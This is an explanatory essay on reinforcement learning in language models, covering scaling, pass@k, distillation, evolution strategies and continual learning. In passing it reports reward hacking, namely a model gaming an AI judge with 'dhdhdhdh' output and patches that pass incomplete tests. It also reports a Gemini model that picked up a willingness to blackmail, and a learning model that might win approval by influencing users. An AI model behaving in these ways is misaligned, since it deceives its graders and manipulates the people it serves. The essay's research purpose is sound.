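OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with RL to write a long chain of thought before answering. They score 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although all three were about equally good at prediction after pretraining. GPT-4.5, a larger model that doesn't reason at length, has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3. The Claude models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, and most of their gain came with 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) explains that Claude's loss of 0.279 can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.904 because each company measures loss on its own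 code.

A gap of 22 points is large. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. At those rates, 22 points is about 19 months of progress at the frontier, or nearly four years of progress for models that don't reason. The timing doesn't fit RL perfectly, because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model.

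GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 but had a similar loss. From this, Mowshowitz (2026) infers in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

### Other explanations for the gap

Comparing models at equal loss measures the combined effect of everything that happens after pretraining, not just RL. The most important complication is that developers often train a model on synthetic reasoning data (worked reasoning, much of it written by other models) before RL starts. This could raise benchmark scores a lot while barely changing how well the model predicts OpenAI's code, so the comparison would overstate RL's contribution. Beren Millidge estimates that such data gets a model about 80% of the way, which suggests the error could be large.

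Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* shows that RL can work without synthetic data in pretraining or examples of reasoning before RL. The model it describes learned from 30 trillion tokens of human-written material and had extra training on science, mathematics and code. RL then improved it steadily over thousands of steps, and it reached 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition. So a good base model and RL are enough for strong reasoning, but this doesn't show how OpenAI trained o3.

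Longer answers also make it harder to tell how much capability comes from RL. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) compares Claude 3.6 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, at different answer lengths. At the same number of tokens, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from using about thirty times as many tokens. RL deserves some credit for training the model to use those tokens productively, but users pay for them every time they ask a question.

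The measurements have weaknesses too. OpenAI's test text is a small sample of code. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort comparisons across that change. Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact. Kaplan points out that a developer can alter the loss without harming the finished model, for example by changing how training slows down at the end of pretraining. Developers concentrate RL on subjects that benchmarks cover, such as mathematics and code, so the capability score may overstate how much a model has improved in other subjects.

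GPT-4o's score of 127 also came after post-training, which included human feedback. The 22 points therefore measure what later training and longer reasoning added, and exclude whatever RL had already contributed to GPT-4o.

### The case for pretraining

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most methods in modern AI are "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. He published the company's model losses to support tracking them across the industry. Raschka similarly describes pretraining as supplying knowledge, post-training as giving the model access to it, and the surrounding software as letting the model apply it.

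overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model with a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. An unreleased model from November 2026 had already reached 0.732.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the old rate, going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years. The estimated speedup depends on only a few recent models, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

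The capability index didn't speed up to the same extent. Perhaps post-training was adding less by then, or a given fall in loss doesn't always produce the same improvement on benchmarks. Pretraining and post-training both still seem to matter in Anthropic's 2026 models. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with almost the same loss (0.248 against 0.250). Fable 5.2 then gained another 4.8 points while its loss fell to 0.237. However, an internal Anthropic model from August scored 1.6 points lower than Claude Opus 5.5 despite having a lower loss.

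Pachocki's claim is compatible with Kaplan's figures. Without its later training, o3 might score roughly what GPT-4o does. Without pretraining, it would score almost nothing, because a language model that starts from random parameters almost never produces an answer that earns reward. Each stage can therefore be necessary for most of the final score, so their shares needn't add up to 100%. Kaplan's evidence concerns the narrower and more answerable question of which stage changed between particular models.

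### How much can a pass-or-fail grade teach?

An attempt at the date bug may take thousands of tokens, after which the agent learns only whether it passed. Ord measured how little information this is in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). The usual unit is the bit, the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If attempts succeed with probability $p$, the grade carries on average

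$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Success rate | Average information per attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 25% | 0.81 bits |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |

A pass-or-fail result carries at most 1 bit of information per attempt on average, when the success rate is 50%. At a success rate of 1%, a pass carries 6.6 bits because it is surprising, but it happens only once in a hundred attempts, and each failure carries about 0.01 bits.

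Pretraining gives feedback on every token. Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits for most of training, so 10,000 tokens of text supply about 30,000 bits. A reinforcement learning attempt of the same length supplies at most 1 bit. For an agent that uses a million tokens per attempt, the ratio is about three million to one.

These are upper limits on what a model could learn. Ord cautions that much of the information in pretraining is nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, while information about success at a task is almost always useful. Partial credit raises the limit. A reward equal to the share of 100 tests passed has 101 possible values and could carry up to 6.7 bits, though some of that information would be misleading, as with patch B.

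A few bits of information can also be enough if the model learned most of what it needs in pretraining. Choosing one approach out of a thousand takes about 10 bits. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens of each answer raised Olmo-3-7B, a base model, from 42% to 78% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. The version trained with RL scored 75%. Specifying two tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes at most 33 bits, which pass-or-fail grades could in principle supply in a few dozen attempts.

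Ord suspects that the shortage of information limits how broadly RL improves a model. Pretraining on all kinds of text taught GPT-3 and GPT-4 abilities that nobody had planned. RL can take a model far beyond human level at one task, but DeepMind once had an agent that was superhuman at Go yet couldn't play tic-tac-toe against a child. Ord predicts that fewer unplanned abilities will appear as developers rely more on RL.

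### Does RL repay more computing power?

Ord's second argument is that RL training takes more computing power than inference, the process of answering questions, to produce the same gain in accuracy. When OpenAI launched o1, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME. A 100-fold increase in computing power for inference raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while a 100-fold increase for RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL training would need a 10,000-fold increase to raise accuracy from 20% to 80%. A later chart of o1 and o3 shows a similar rate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL training.

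Scaling up RL nevertheless improved models at little extra cost at first, because developers were using so little of it. If RL takes 1% as much computing power as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total cost of training by only 9%. Once RL takes as much computing power as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive. Ord concluded in November 2025 that developers could make perhaps one or two more tenfold increases before further gains became expensive.

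This evidence comes mainly from one company and one competition, and Ord had to read the rates off charts without absolute amounts of computing power. He also expected the straight lines to be the middle of an S-shaped curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri and colleagues, fitted such a curve to RL training runs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since added their results, gives the formula as

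$$r_C=r_0+\frac{A-r_0}{1+\left(C_{\text{mid}}/C\right)^B}$$

Here $r_C$ is the pass rate after using computing power $C$ on RL, $r_0$ is the starting rate and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing power needed for half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Suppose the model starts at 20%, the ceiling is 80% and $B$ is 1. Three tenfold increases in computing power, beginning at a tenth of $C_{\text{mid}}$, take the pass rate from 25% to 50%, then 75%, then 79%. The last increase uses the most computing power but adds only a few percentage points.

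A better base model changes how performance scales with RL computing power. In experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, a large model outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much RL computing power. Ord's exchange rate therefore can't be the same for every base model.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured how the two stages interact. Varying both on large language models would cost too much, so they used chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and then trained them with RL on puzzles. The reward was 1 if every move in the solution was right and 0 otherwise. From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL they derived the law

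$$R=f(L)+g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $R$ is the share of puzzles solved on the first try. The first term depends on pretraining loss $L$ and gives the score at a fixed amount of RL, $C_{\text{ref}}$. The second term adds $g$ for each tenfold increase in RL. Shen and colleagues found that $g$ grows with the number of pretraining tokens $T$ and, more weakly, with model size $N$. More pretraining therefore raises both the score at $C_{\text{ref}}$ and the gain from each tenfold increase in RL. The law describes the middle of the S-curve and fails when a model solves nearly all the puzzles.

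This supports Ord's claim that returns to RL diminish, but it doesn't follow that developers should spend little on it. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share of the budget for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Under the fitted law, the best share is about 20% to 28% across model sizes. Ord's rates imply a similar split. He estimates that a 100-fold increase in pretraining gives the same gain as a million-fold increase in RL, so a tenfold increase in pretraining gives three times the gain of a tenfold increase in RL. If the gains simply add, the best split is three-quarters pretraining and one-quarter RL, whatever the budget.

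The agreement may be a coincidence, because the chess models are small and Ord's estimate is rough. But Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics when they applied RL to a 1-billion-parameter language model at 14 points in its pretraining. Lower loss predicted a higher score after RL, and more pretraining made RL more productive.

Other 2026 studies are more cautious about prediction. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed that the same simple model of RL can produce both the S-curve and the straight line, but how well either predicted later training depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test. At Google DeepMind, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, predicted results in two video games after increasing computing power up to 100-fold. They had to rank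 agents against one another because average reward was too erratic. Designers choose the sizes of rewards for their own reasons, so reward may jump when an agent has improved only slightly. The DeepMind team doubts that every RL environment has a scaling law.

Ord's forecast also assumes that training methods stay about as efficient. A few months before OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply, he wrote that pretraining progress had stalled. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, which Kaplan attributes to better algorithms. If RL algorithms improve as quickly, developers could get further than Ord expected without a million times more hardware.

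### New abilities or more reliable ones?

RL might teach a model to do something new, or it might make the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these with pass@$k$, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving it at least once is $1-(1-p)^k$.

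In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that models trained with RL did better than their base models on the first attempt, but that the base models caught up or overtook them when both had many attempts. They concluded that RL mainly favours reasoning the base model could already produce. A made-up example with two problems shows how training can raise one measure and lower the other:

| | Base model | After RL |
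|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem 1 | 20% | 90% |
| Success rate on problem 2 | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 11% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Several later results fit this account. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) attributes the improvement on hard competition problems to a few decisions that the base model would not make. Pan and colleagues cite a proof that RL of this kind can't make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

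The proof is less restrictive than it sounds, because a language model gives every possible token some probability, however small, and so could in principle generate any mathematical proof by chance. It means little to say that a model already had an ability if that ability would have appeared once in a billion attempts. Lucky guesses also inflate pass@$k$. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

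Critics of Yue and colleagues reply that RL needs longer training to add anything new. According to Cheng and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that prolonged training let a model solve a wider range of problems, mainly where the base model had done badly. Training can also stall on problems that the model never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which usually means practising on easier problems before harder ones, can overcome this stalling.

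Cheng and colleagues found support for both sides. They trained two models on 48,000 mathematics problems and gave them up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. Usually, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had reported. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, RL raised one model's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on a programming test, so neither result holds for RL in general.

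They also compared the strategies in the models' answers. After RL, a model used fewer strategies per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers used one that was absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 answers after RL used a faster binary search. This is weaker evidence of novelty than it seems, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of sets of 16 answers.

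Researchers can study this more closely in chess because they can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move. On easy puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves, which helps explain why most models were barely more likely to solve a puzzle within 16 attempts.

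All these experiments used small models and far less RL than frontier developers use, so they can't settle what RL contributed to the mathematical results of 2026. To find out, a developer would have to give the base model very many attempts at the same problems and check them all.

Reliability and ability become harder to tell apart on long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 100-step task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. If RL only made each step more reliable, the agent would still seem to a user to have gained a new ability.

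Reliability also matters more when nobody can check the result. Suppose a base model writes the correct patch for the date library in 1% of attempts. A hundred attempts would include a correct patch 63% of the time, but the user would need a test for the year 1900 to identify it. With such a test, sampling many patches could substitute for RL and use less compute.

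## Could other training methods replace reinforcement learning in language models?

No developer is known to have built a leading 2026 model without RL, but several have replaced the last stage of RL with a form of imitation. The main reason to look for alternatives is that a model learns little from each attempt in RL. An agent may work for hours and get one score, which the update applies to everything the agent did.

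Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, complained in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*) that RL reinforces even the wrong turns in a successful attempt. If a model makes 100 attempts at a maths problem and three reach the right answer, RL makes every token of those three more likely. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person who had solved the problem would go back over the work and decide which parts had helped.

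The wrong turns do cancel out on average. Suppose 10 of 100 attempts at the date bug pass, so each pass has a weight of 0.9 and each failure −0.1. If half of the passes and half of the failures open an irrelevant file, the total weight on opening it is 5 × 0.9 − 45 × 0.1 = 0. But if 7 of the 10 passes happen to open it, the total is 1.8, and the update makes the model more likely to open a file that doesn't help. The problem is therefore noise, which a developer can reduce by paying for more attempts.

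An AI judge could score each step instead, but Karpathy warned that RL exploits flaws in such judges. In one case, a model's reward suddenly became perfect because its solutions trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", which had never appeared in the judge's training data. He thought training against a judge might work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000. That now looks too pessimistic, since DeepSeek had already used preference rewards for 400 steps and developers rely heavily on AI graders.

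Karpathy also thought that earlier methods were much worse than RL. Two months later, he described RL with verifiable rewards as the new major stage of training (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Imitating the attempts that worked

The simplest alternative, called rejection sampling, keeps the grader but replaces the RL update with supervised fine-tuning. The model makes several attempts at each task, and the developer discards those that fail a check or score badly on a reward model, then trains the model to imitate the rest.

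Filtering a model's attempts and training only on the successes is closer to RL than it looks. In the REINFORCE update, an attempt's weight is its reward minus a baseline. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the baseline is zero, successes have a weight of 1 and failures have a weight of 0, so the update is the same as supervised training on the successes, provided the attempts come from the current model. Lambert makes the same point in the RLHF Book's *Q&A 3* and adds that the important difference is the lack of negative weights, because a model trained only on successes can't learn from its own mistakes. For example, if seven of eight attempts pass, GRPO gives the failure a weight of −2.65, while filtering discards it and trains only on the seven successes, which the model could already produce.

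Meta used filtering at large scale for Llama 3 in 2024. According to Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, in each of six rounds Meta used a reward model to pick the best of several answers, then applied supervised fine-tuning, followed by direct preference optimisation. The reward model served only as a filter, and Meta used no online RL.

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), Wei Xiong and colleagues compared filtered training with GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Filtered training averaged about 50% on three maths benchmarks and GRPO about 54%. Adding two corrections from RL to filtered training closed over half of the gap. Filtered training improved faster at first but fell behind as the model's answers became less varied. The four-point gap is small, but the experiment covered only short problems with known answers.

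The filter serves the same purpose as the reward and has the same weaknesses. Patch A passes the filter if no test covers 1900. If the filter is a reward model, choosing the best of too many answers favors answers that the model overrates, as Gao and colleagues showed with their best-of-$n$ curve.

### Distillation on the student's own attempts

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, usually by training on the teacher's transcripts. If the student then makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it ends up in a situation that none of the transcripts cover, and makes further mistakes.

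On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the attempt and the teacher score it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) gives each token $x_t$ the reward

$$r_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is everything before that token. The reward is positive if the teacher was more likely than the student to write the token, and negative if less likely. Its average over the student's own writing is minus the KL divergence between student and teacher, so the highest possible average is zero, reached when the two behave identically.

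Suppose the student has written that a year is a leap year if it is divisible by four. It assigns 90% probability to stopping there and 10% to adding the century rule, while the teacher assigns 5% and 95%. Stopping gets a reward of log(0.05/0.9) = −2.89, and adding the rule gets log(0.95/0.1) = +2.25. The rewards are computed from these probabilities, so the student learns where it went wrong without anyone running a test.

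Thinking Machines Lab shows this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because they melt. The student model treated the question as arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens where the reasoning first went wrong, but hardly penalised the final answer, because it was predictable from the tokens before it. This is much like the review Karpathy wanted.

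The team behind Alibaba's Qwen3 models compared the method with RL on an 8-billion-parameter model, starting from the same kind of supervised training:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a teacher's transcripts | 55.0% | not reported |
| Then RL | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher than RL in a tenth of the computing hours, but that figure excludes the training of the teacher, which had itself been through RL. Thinking Machines Lab ran a more controlled comparison, training an 8-billion-parameter base model with RL and then using the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched the RL-trained model in 7 to 10 times fewer steps and with 50 to 100 times less computing power. The lab's explanation is that RL spends most of its computing power searching for a good strategy, while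 copying a known strategy takes little.

The method therefore reduces the compute needed to pass on RL's results, but a company at the frontier has no better model to copy and still has to do the search. A high score always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns a high probability, which is why Thinking Machines Lab calls the reward "unhackable". But if the teacher has learned to special-case the four dates, the student will learn to do so too.

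Developers adopted the method quickly in 2026. These are the recipes in the Interconnects review:

| Model | Where RL comes in | How the results end up in one model |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | About six specialist teachers | On-policy distillation |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialist teachers | On-policy distillation |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | More than ten specialist teachers | Two rounds of on-policy distillation |
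| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | Three specialists, then a final stage | Supervised training on the specialists' transcripts |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | Reasoning, agent and general stages in turn | One model throughout, with distillation between stages |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | Joint training on text and images | One model throughout |

DeepSeek went furthest. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model of 1.6 trillion parameters for which on-policy distillation "entirely replaced" the stage that had mixed several kinds of RL. The student minimises a weighted sum of its KL divergences from $N$ teachers:

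$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{E_i}$ is teacher $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, which usually reflects how important DeepSeek considers that teacher's subject. DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every possible next token because scoring only the token the student wrote gave noisy updates and often made training unstable.

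DeepSeek trained each teacher with supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO. For tasks that are hard to check, it wrote rubrics and dropped conventional reward models. The model being trained also acted as the judge, and RL improved both its answers and its judging. So reward design still matters, but it happens earlier, when DeepSeek trains the teachers.

The Interconnects review gives three reasons for the change. First, RL became expensive, and when one run mixes mathematics, code and agent tasks, improving performance on one eventually worsens performance on another. Second, specialists cost little to make and let a large company divide the work among teams. Third, researchers had become better at on-policy distillation. Lambert said in November 2026 that the latest GPT models also use the method. In the same lecture, he showed a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training, including RL, rose from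 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing use in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. The later figures are projections, but the growing share suggests that RL isn't being phased out.

### Evolving the weights or the prompt

Evolution strategies avoid the question of which token deserves credit by scoring whole models. The developer makes $N$ copies of a model, adds different random noise $\varepsilon_i$ to each copy's parameters and runs every copy on the tasks. The original parameters then move towards the noise that did well:

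$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde R_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\tilde R_i$ is the copy's score, rescaled against the rest of the group as in GRPO, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The developer doesn't have to compute a gradient and can use a score given after a million tokens as easily as one given after ten.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Xin Qiu and colleagues used random noise to search billions of parameters with only 30 copies of the model, which most researchers had assumed wouldn't work. On their main test, a puzzle called Countdown in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from about 31% to 67%, compared with about 55% for the best RL run. They also reported less reward hacking. However, one narrow puzzle is weak evidence. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in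 LLMs* (2026) found that on mathematics and reasoning, the method came close to the RL method GRPO but didn't match it. It also damaged the model's existing abilities much more, because its updates changed far more of the parameters.

GEPA, a method that Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, leaves the parameters alone and evolves the prompt. It works in a loop:

1. The system attempts a few tasks with one of the prompts in a pool.
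2. A language model reads the transcripts, with any error messages or grader's comments, and works out what went wrong.
3. It writes a new prompt, which joins the pool if it scores better on those tasks.
4. The next round starts from a prompt that is the best so far on at least one task, which keeps different approaches alive.

For the date library, the new prompt might tell the agent to check century years whenever it handles dates. The original comparison used a model with 8 billion parameters and four tasks, including answering questions from several documents. GEPA beat GRPO by 10% on average and by up to 20%. It used up to 35 times fewer attempts, roughly 700 compared with GRPO's 24,000.

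A written lesson can contain far more information than a pass-or-fail grade, which carries at most one bit, so GEPA's advantage is plausible when attempts are scarce. But a prompt can only bring out what the model can already do, and a lesson about dates doesn't improve its programming in general. A company that can run millions of attempts has less reason to use GEPA. The 2026 recipes in the Interconnects summary include neither evolution strategies nor GEPA.

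Both methods need a fitness score, which is a reward function under another name. GEPA also needs a model that diagnoses failures correctly.

### Turning written feedback into an update

A failing test usually produces a message as well as a reward of zero, but RL trains only on the reward. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), by Jonas Hübotter and colleagues, uses the message for training. Suppose the agent submits patch A and the test suite reports that the library accepted 29 February 1900. The same model then processes its attempt again with this message in its input, and gives a lower probability to the step where it left out the century rule. Training moves the probabilities the model gives without the message towards those it gives with the message, so the model acts as its own teacher.

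On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with GRPO. The method requires a model capable enough to interpret feedback on its mistakes.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tested self-teaching on models that reason at length. In this method, one copy of the model teaches another and gets extra information, such as the solution to a maths problem. Self-teaching made all five of the Qwen3 and OLMo models they tested worse at long reasoning, even though such models might be expected to benefit most because they can check and correct their own work. This may be because a teacher that has seen the answer doesn't need to explore or double-check, so the student learns to skip those steps too.

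Feedback replaces the reward here. A mistaken comment misleads the student, but the student has less opportunity to exploit the critic than it would under RL, because it learns to write more like it would after reading the comment rather than to raise a score.

### Learning on the job

All these methods train a model before its release. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from June 2026, Patel argues that the most valuable information appears only after release, when the model is used in real organisations and makes mistakes. He estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to running models for users, and almost none of that work improves the model. When a session ends, the model loses whatever it learned in it.

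Moving it into the weights is difficult because gradient updates need so much data. Patel's example of a product that already learns from use is Cursor's autocomplete, which handles more than 400 million requests a day. It learns the same thing for all its users, namely which suggested edits people accept. An office assistant would have to learn different things for each employer from a few examples. Baseten (2026) similarly points out that an employee may get an instruction once and have to follow it forever.

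Patel's preferred solution is the self-teaching method that Kaur and colleagues tested a month later. The teacher is the model with the full record of a week's work in its context, and the student is the same model without that record. In his sketch of late 2027, the user gives a thumbs up or down at the end of the week, and a thumbs up triggers the distillation. Patel sees it as an advantage that this needs no verifiable reward, but the thumbs up is itself a very sparse reward. It decides whether a week of behaviour, including its wrong turns, enters the weights, so Karpathy's complaint applies here too. Kaur and colleagues' results don't rule the idea out, since a teacher that knows how an office works is different from one that knows the answer to a problem, but they are a bad sign for long tasks.

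In a more speculative idea he calls "dreaming", the model would build a simulation of its workplace and practise in it overnight. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, probably beats a human novice after both have had two hours with a new Atari game, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every real step. Planners that use a learned model of the world work in a similar way. Dreaming would still be RL, with the model writing its own environments and therefore its own graders.

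### What gets overwritten

A model that learns new tasks must also retain what it already knows. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning at the same accuracy on a new task and found that models trained with RL consistently forgot less. The further a model had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task, the more it forgot.

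RL can only reinforce answers the model already gives. Suppose there are two good ways to fix a bug, and the model uses the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 0.1%. Always using the first would put the model at a KL divergence of log(1/0.1) = 2.3 from its starting point, compared with log(1/0.001) = 6.9 for the second. RL will nearly always settle on the first. Supervised training moves the model toward its examples, so if a person wrote them in the second style, the model has to move three times as far. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models and attributed it to training on the model's own outputs.

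In a practical test, Thinking Machines Lab tried to teach an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model about the company's internal documents:

| Training | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mix, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

In the last row, distillation from the original model restored most of the lost behaviour without erasing the new knowledge. In another experiment, supervised training of a 32-billion-parameter model on its own answers still made it worse at following instructions. Each batch is a slightly unrepresentative sample, so the model drifts, and the answers it produced earlier gradually stop matching those it would produce now.

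The drawback of RL's small changes to a model is that they can't teach it new knowledge well, according to Thinking Machines Lab. Patel thinks learning little from each attempt may be an advantage on the job, because the model changes only as much as the task requires. The table suggests that a developer will want one kind of update to add facts and another to repair behaviour.

Researchers disagree about how hard the remaining problem is. In his September 2026 discussion with Patel, Millidge said that if superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2036, a failure to solve continual learning could be part of the reason. O'Neill said the answer depends on how far today's combination of transformers and RL is from the best learner that could run on a chip. Baseten's paper cites Millidge's deeper worry that continual learning conflicts with long-term memory. A memory stores pointers to patterns elsewhere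 in the network, and further learning changes those patterns, so an old memory may point to the wrong thing.

The model could keep written notes instead. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that this will be quite useful in 2026 and 2027, because newer models are better at ignoring irrelevant notes. Patel doubts that notes can teach a skill. He compares the model to a student who tries the saxophone once and writes down what went wrong for the next beginner.

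Learning on the job would also change the safety problem. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that much alignment research assumes frozen weights. If the weights kept changing, a company would learn less from testing a model before release about how it behaves a year later. In his 2025 post for Interconnects, Lambert noted that social media feeds already learn from users by trial and error, and said he wouldn't want to try a much stronger version that talks to people privately. Such a model could learn to win approval by influencing the user, as the child in Armstrong and colleagues' example chose which parent to ask.

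### Does reward design outlast RL?

Christiano expected reward engineering to be useful whatever happened to RL. He used the term for replacing a goal that is hard to optimise with an easier, learned substitute, such as a model that predicts human judgements. In an early essay, which Schaefer (2016) posted as *Reward engineering*, Christiano wrote that the approach seemed "relatively robust to changes in AI techniques". This robustness mattered because people working on AI control had to prepare for systems that nobody had yet built.

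The date library gives a quick test of the claim. Under each alternative, something has to distinguish patch A from patch C, and it can fail to:

| Method | What sets the standard | How patch A could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered successes | A check or a reward model | No test covers 1900 |
| On-policy distillation | The teacher's probabilities | The teacher also forgets the century rule |
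| Evolving weights or prompts | A fitness score | No test covers 1900 |
| Written feedback | A critic's comments | The critic overlooks 1900 |
| Learning on the job | A user's thumbs up | The user never enters a date from 1900 |

So the claim holds for these methods, in the sense that somebody has to supply a standard and the model inherits the standard's mistakes. The techniques of reward design carry over less well. A KL penalty or an ensemble of reward models protects a grader against a search that exploits the grader's errors. Filtering and evolution both involve such a search, but training a student model to copy a teacher doesn't.

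Plain imitation is the hardest case for Christiano's argument. In pretraining, a model learns to predict both good and bad text, and nobody grades its behaviour. People do choose the text. DeepSeek, for example, removed templated and automatically generated web pages from V4's training data and prioritised scientific papers. But judging documents is very different from deciding how an agent should behave.

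People who train one model to imitate another can grade the teacher's transcripts and discard the bad ones. This resembles reward design, but it often works badly. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits that a Gemini model had picked up in supervised training, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. Removing some small sets of prompts from the training data didn't remove the trait, but having a different teacher answer those prompts did. The traits were passing from teacher to student through examples that looked harmless, and Engels and Nanda don't yet know how.

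A grader that looks at one transcript at a time can't prevent this, so the choice of teacher matters more than the filter. Engels and Nanda suggest that giving the teacher the right behaviour first, for instance with RL, and then passing it on is easier. Training the teacher with RL would require a reward function.

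## Do the proposed successors to language models depend on reinforcement learning?

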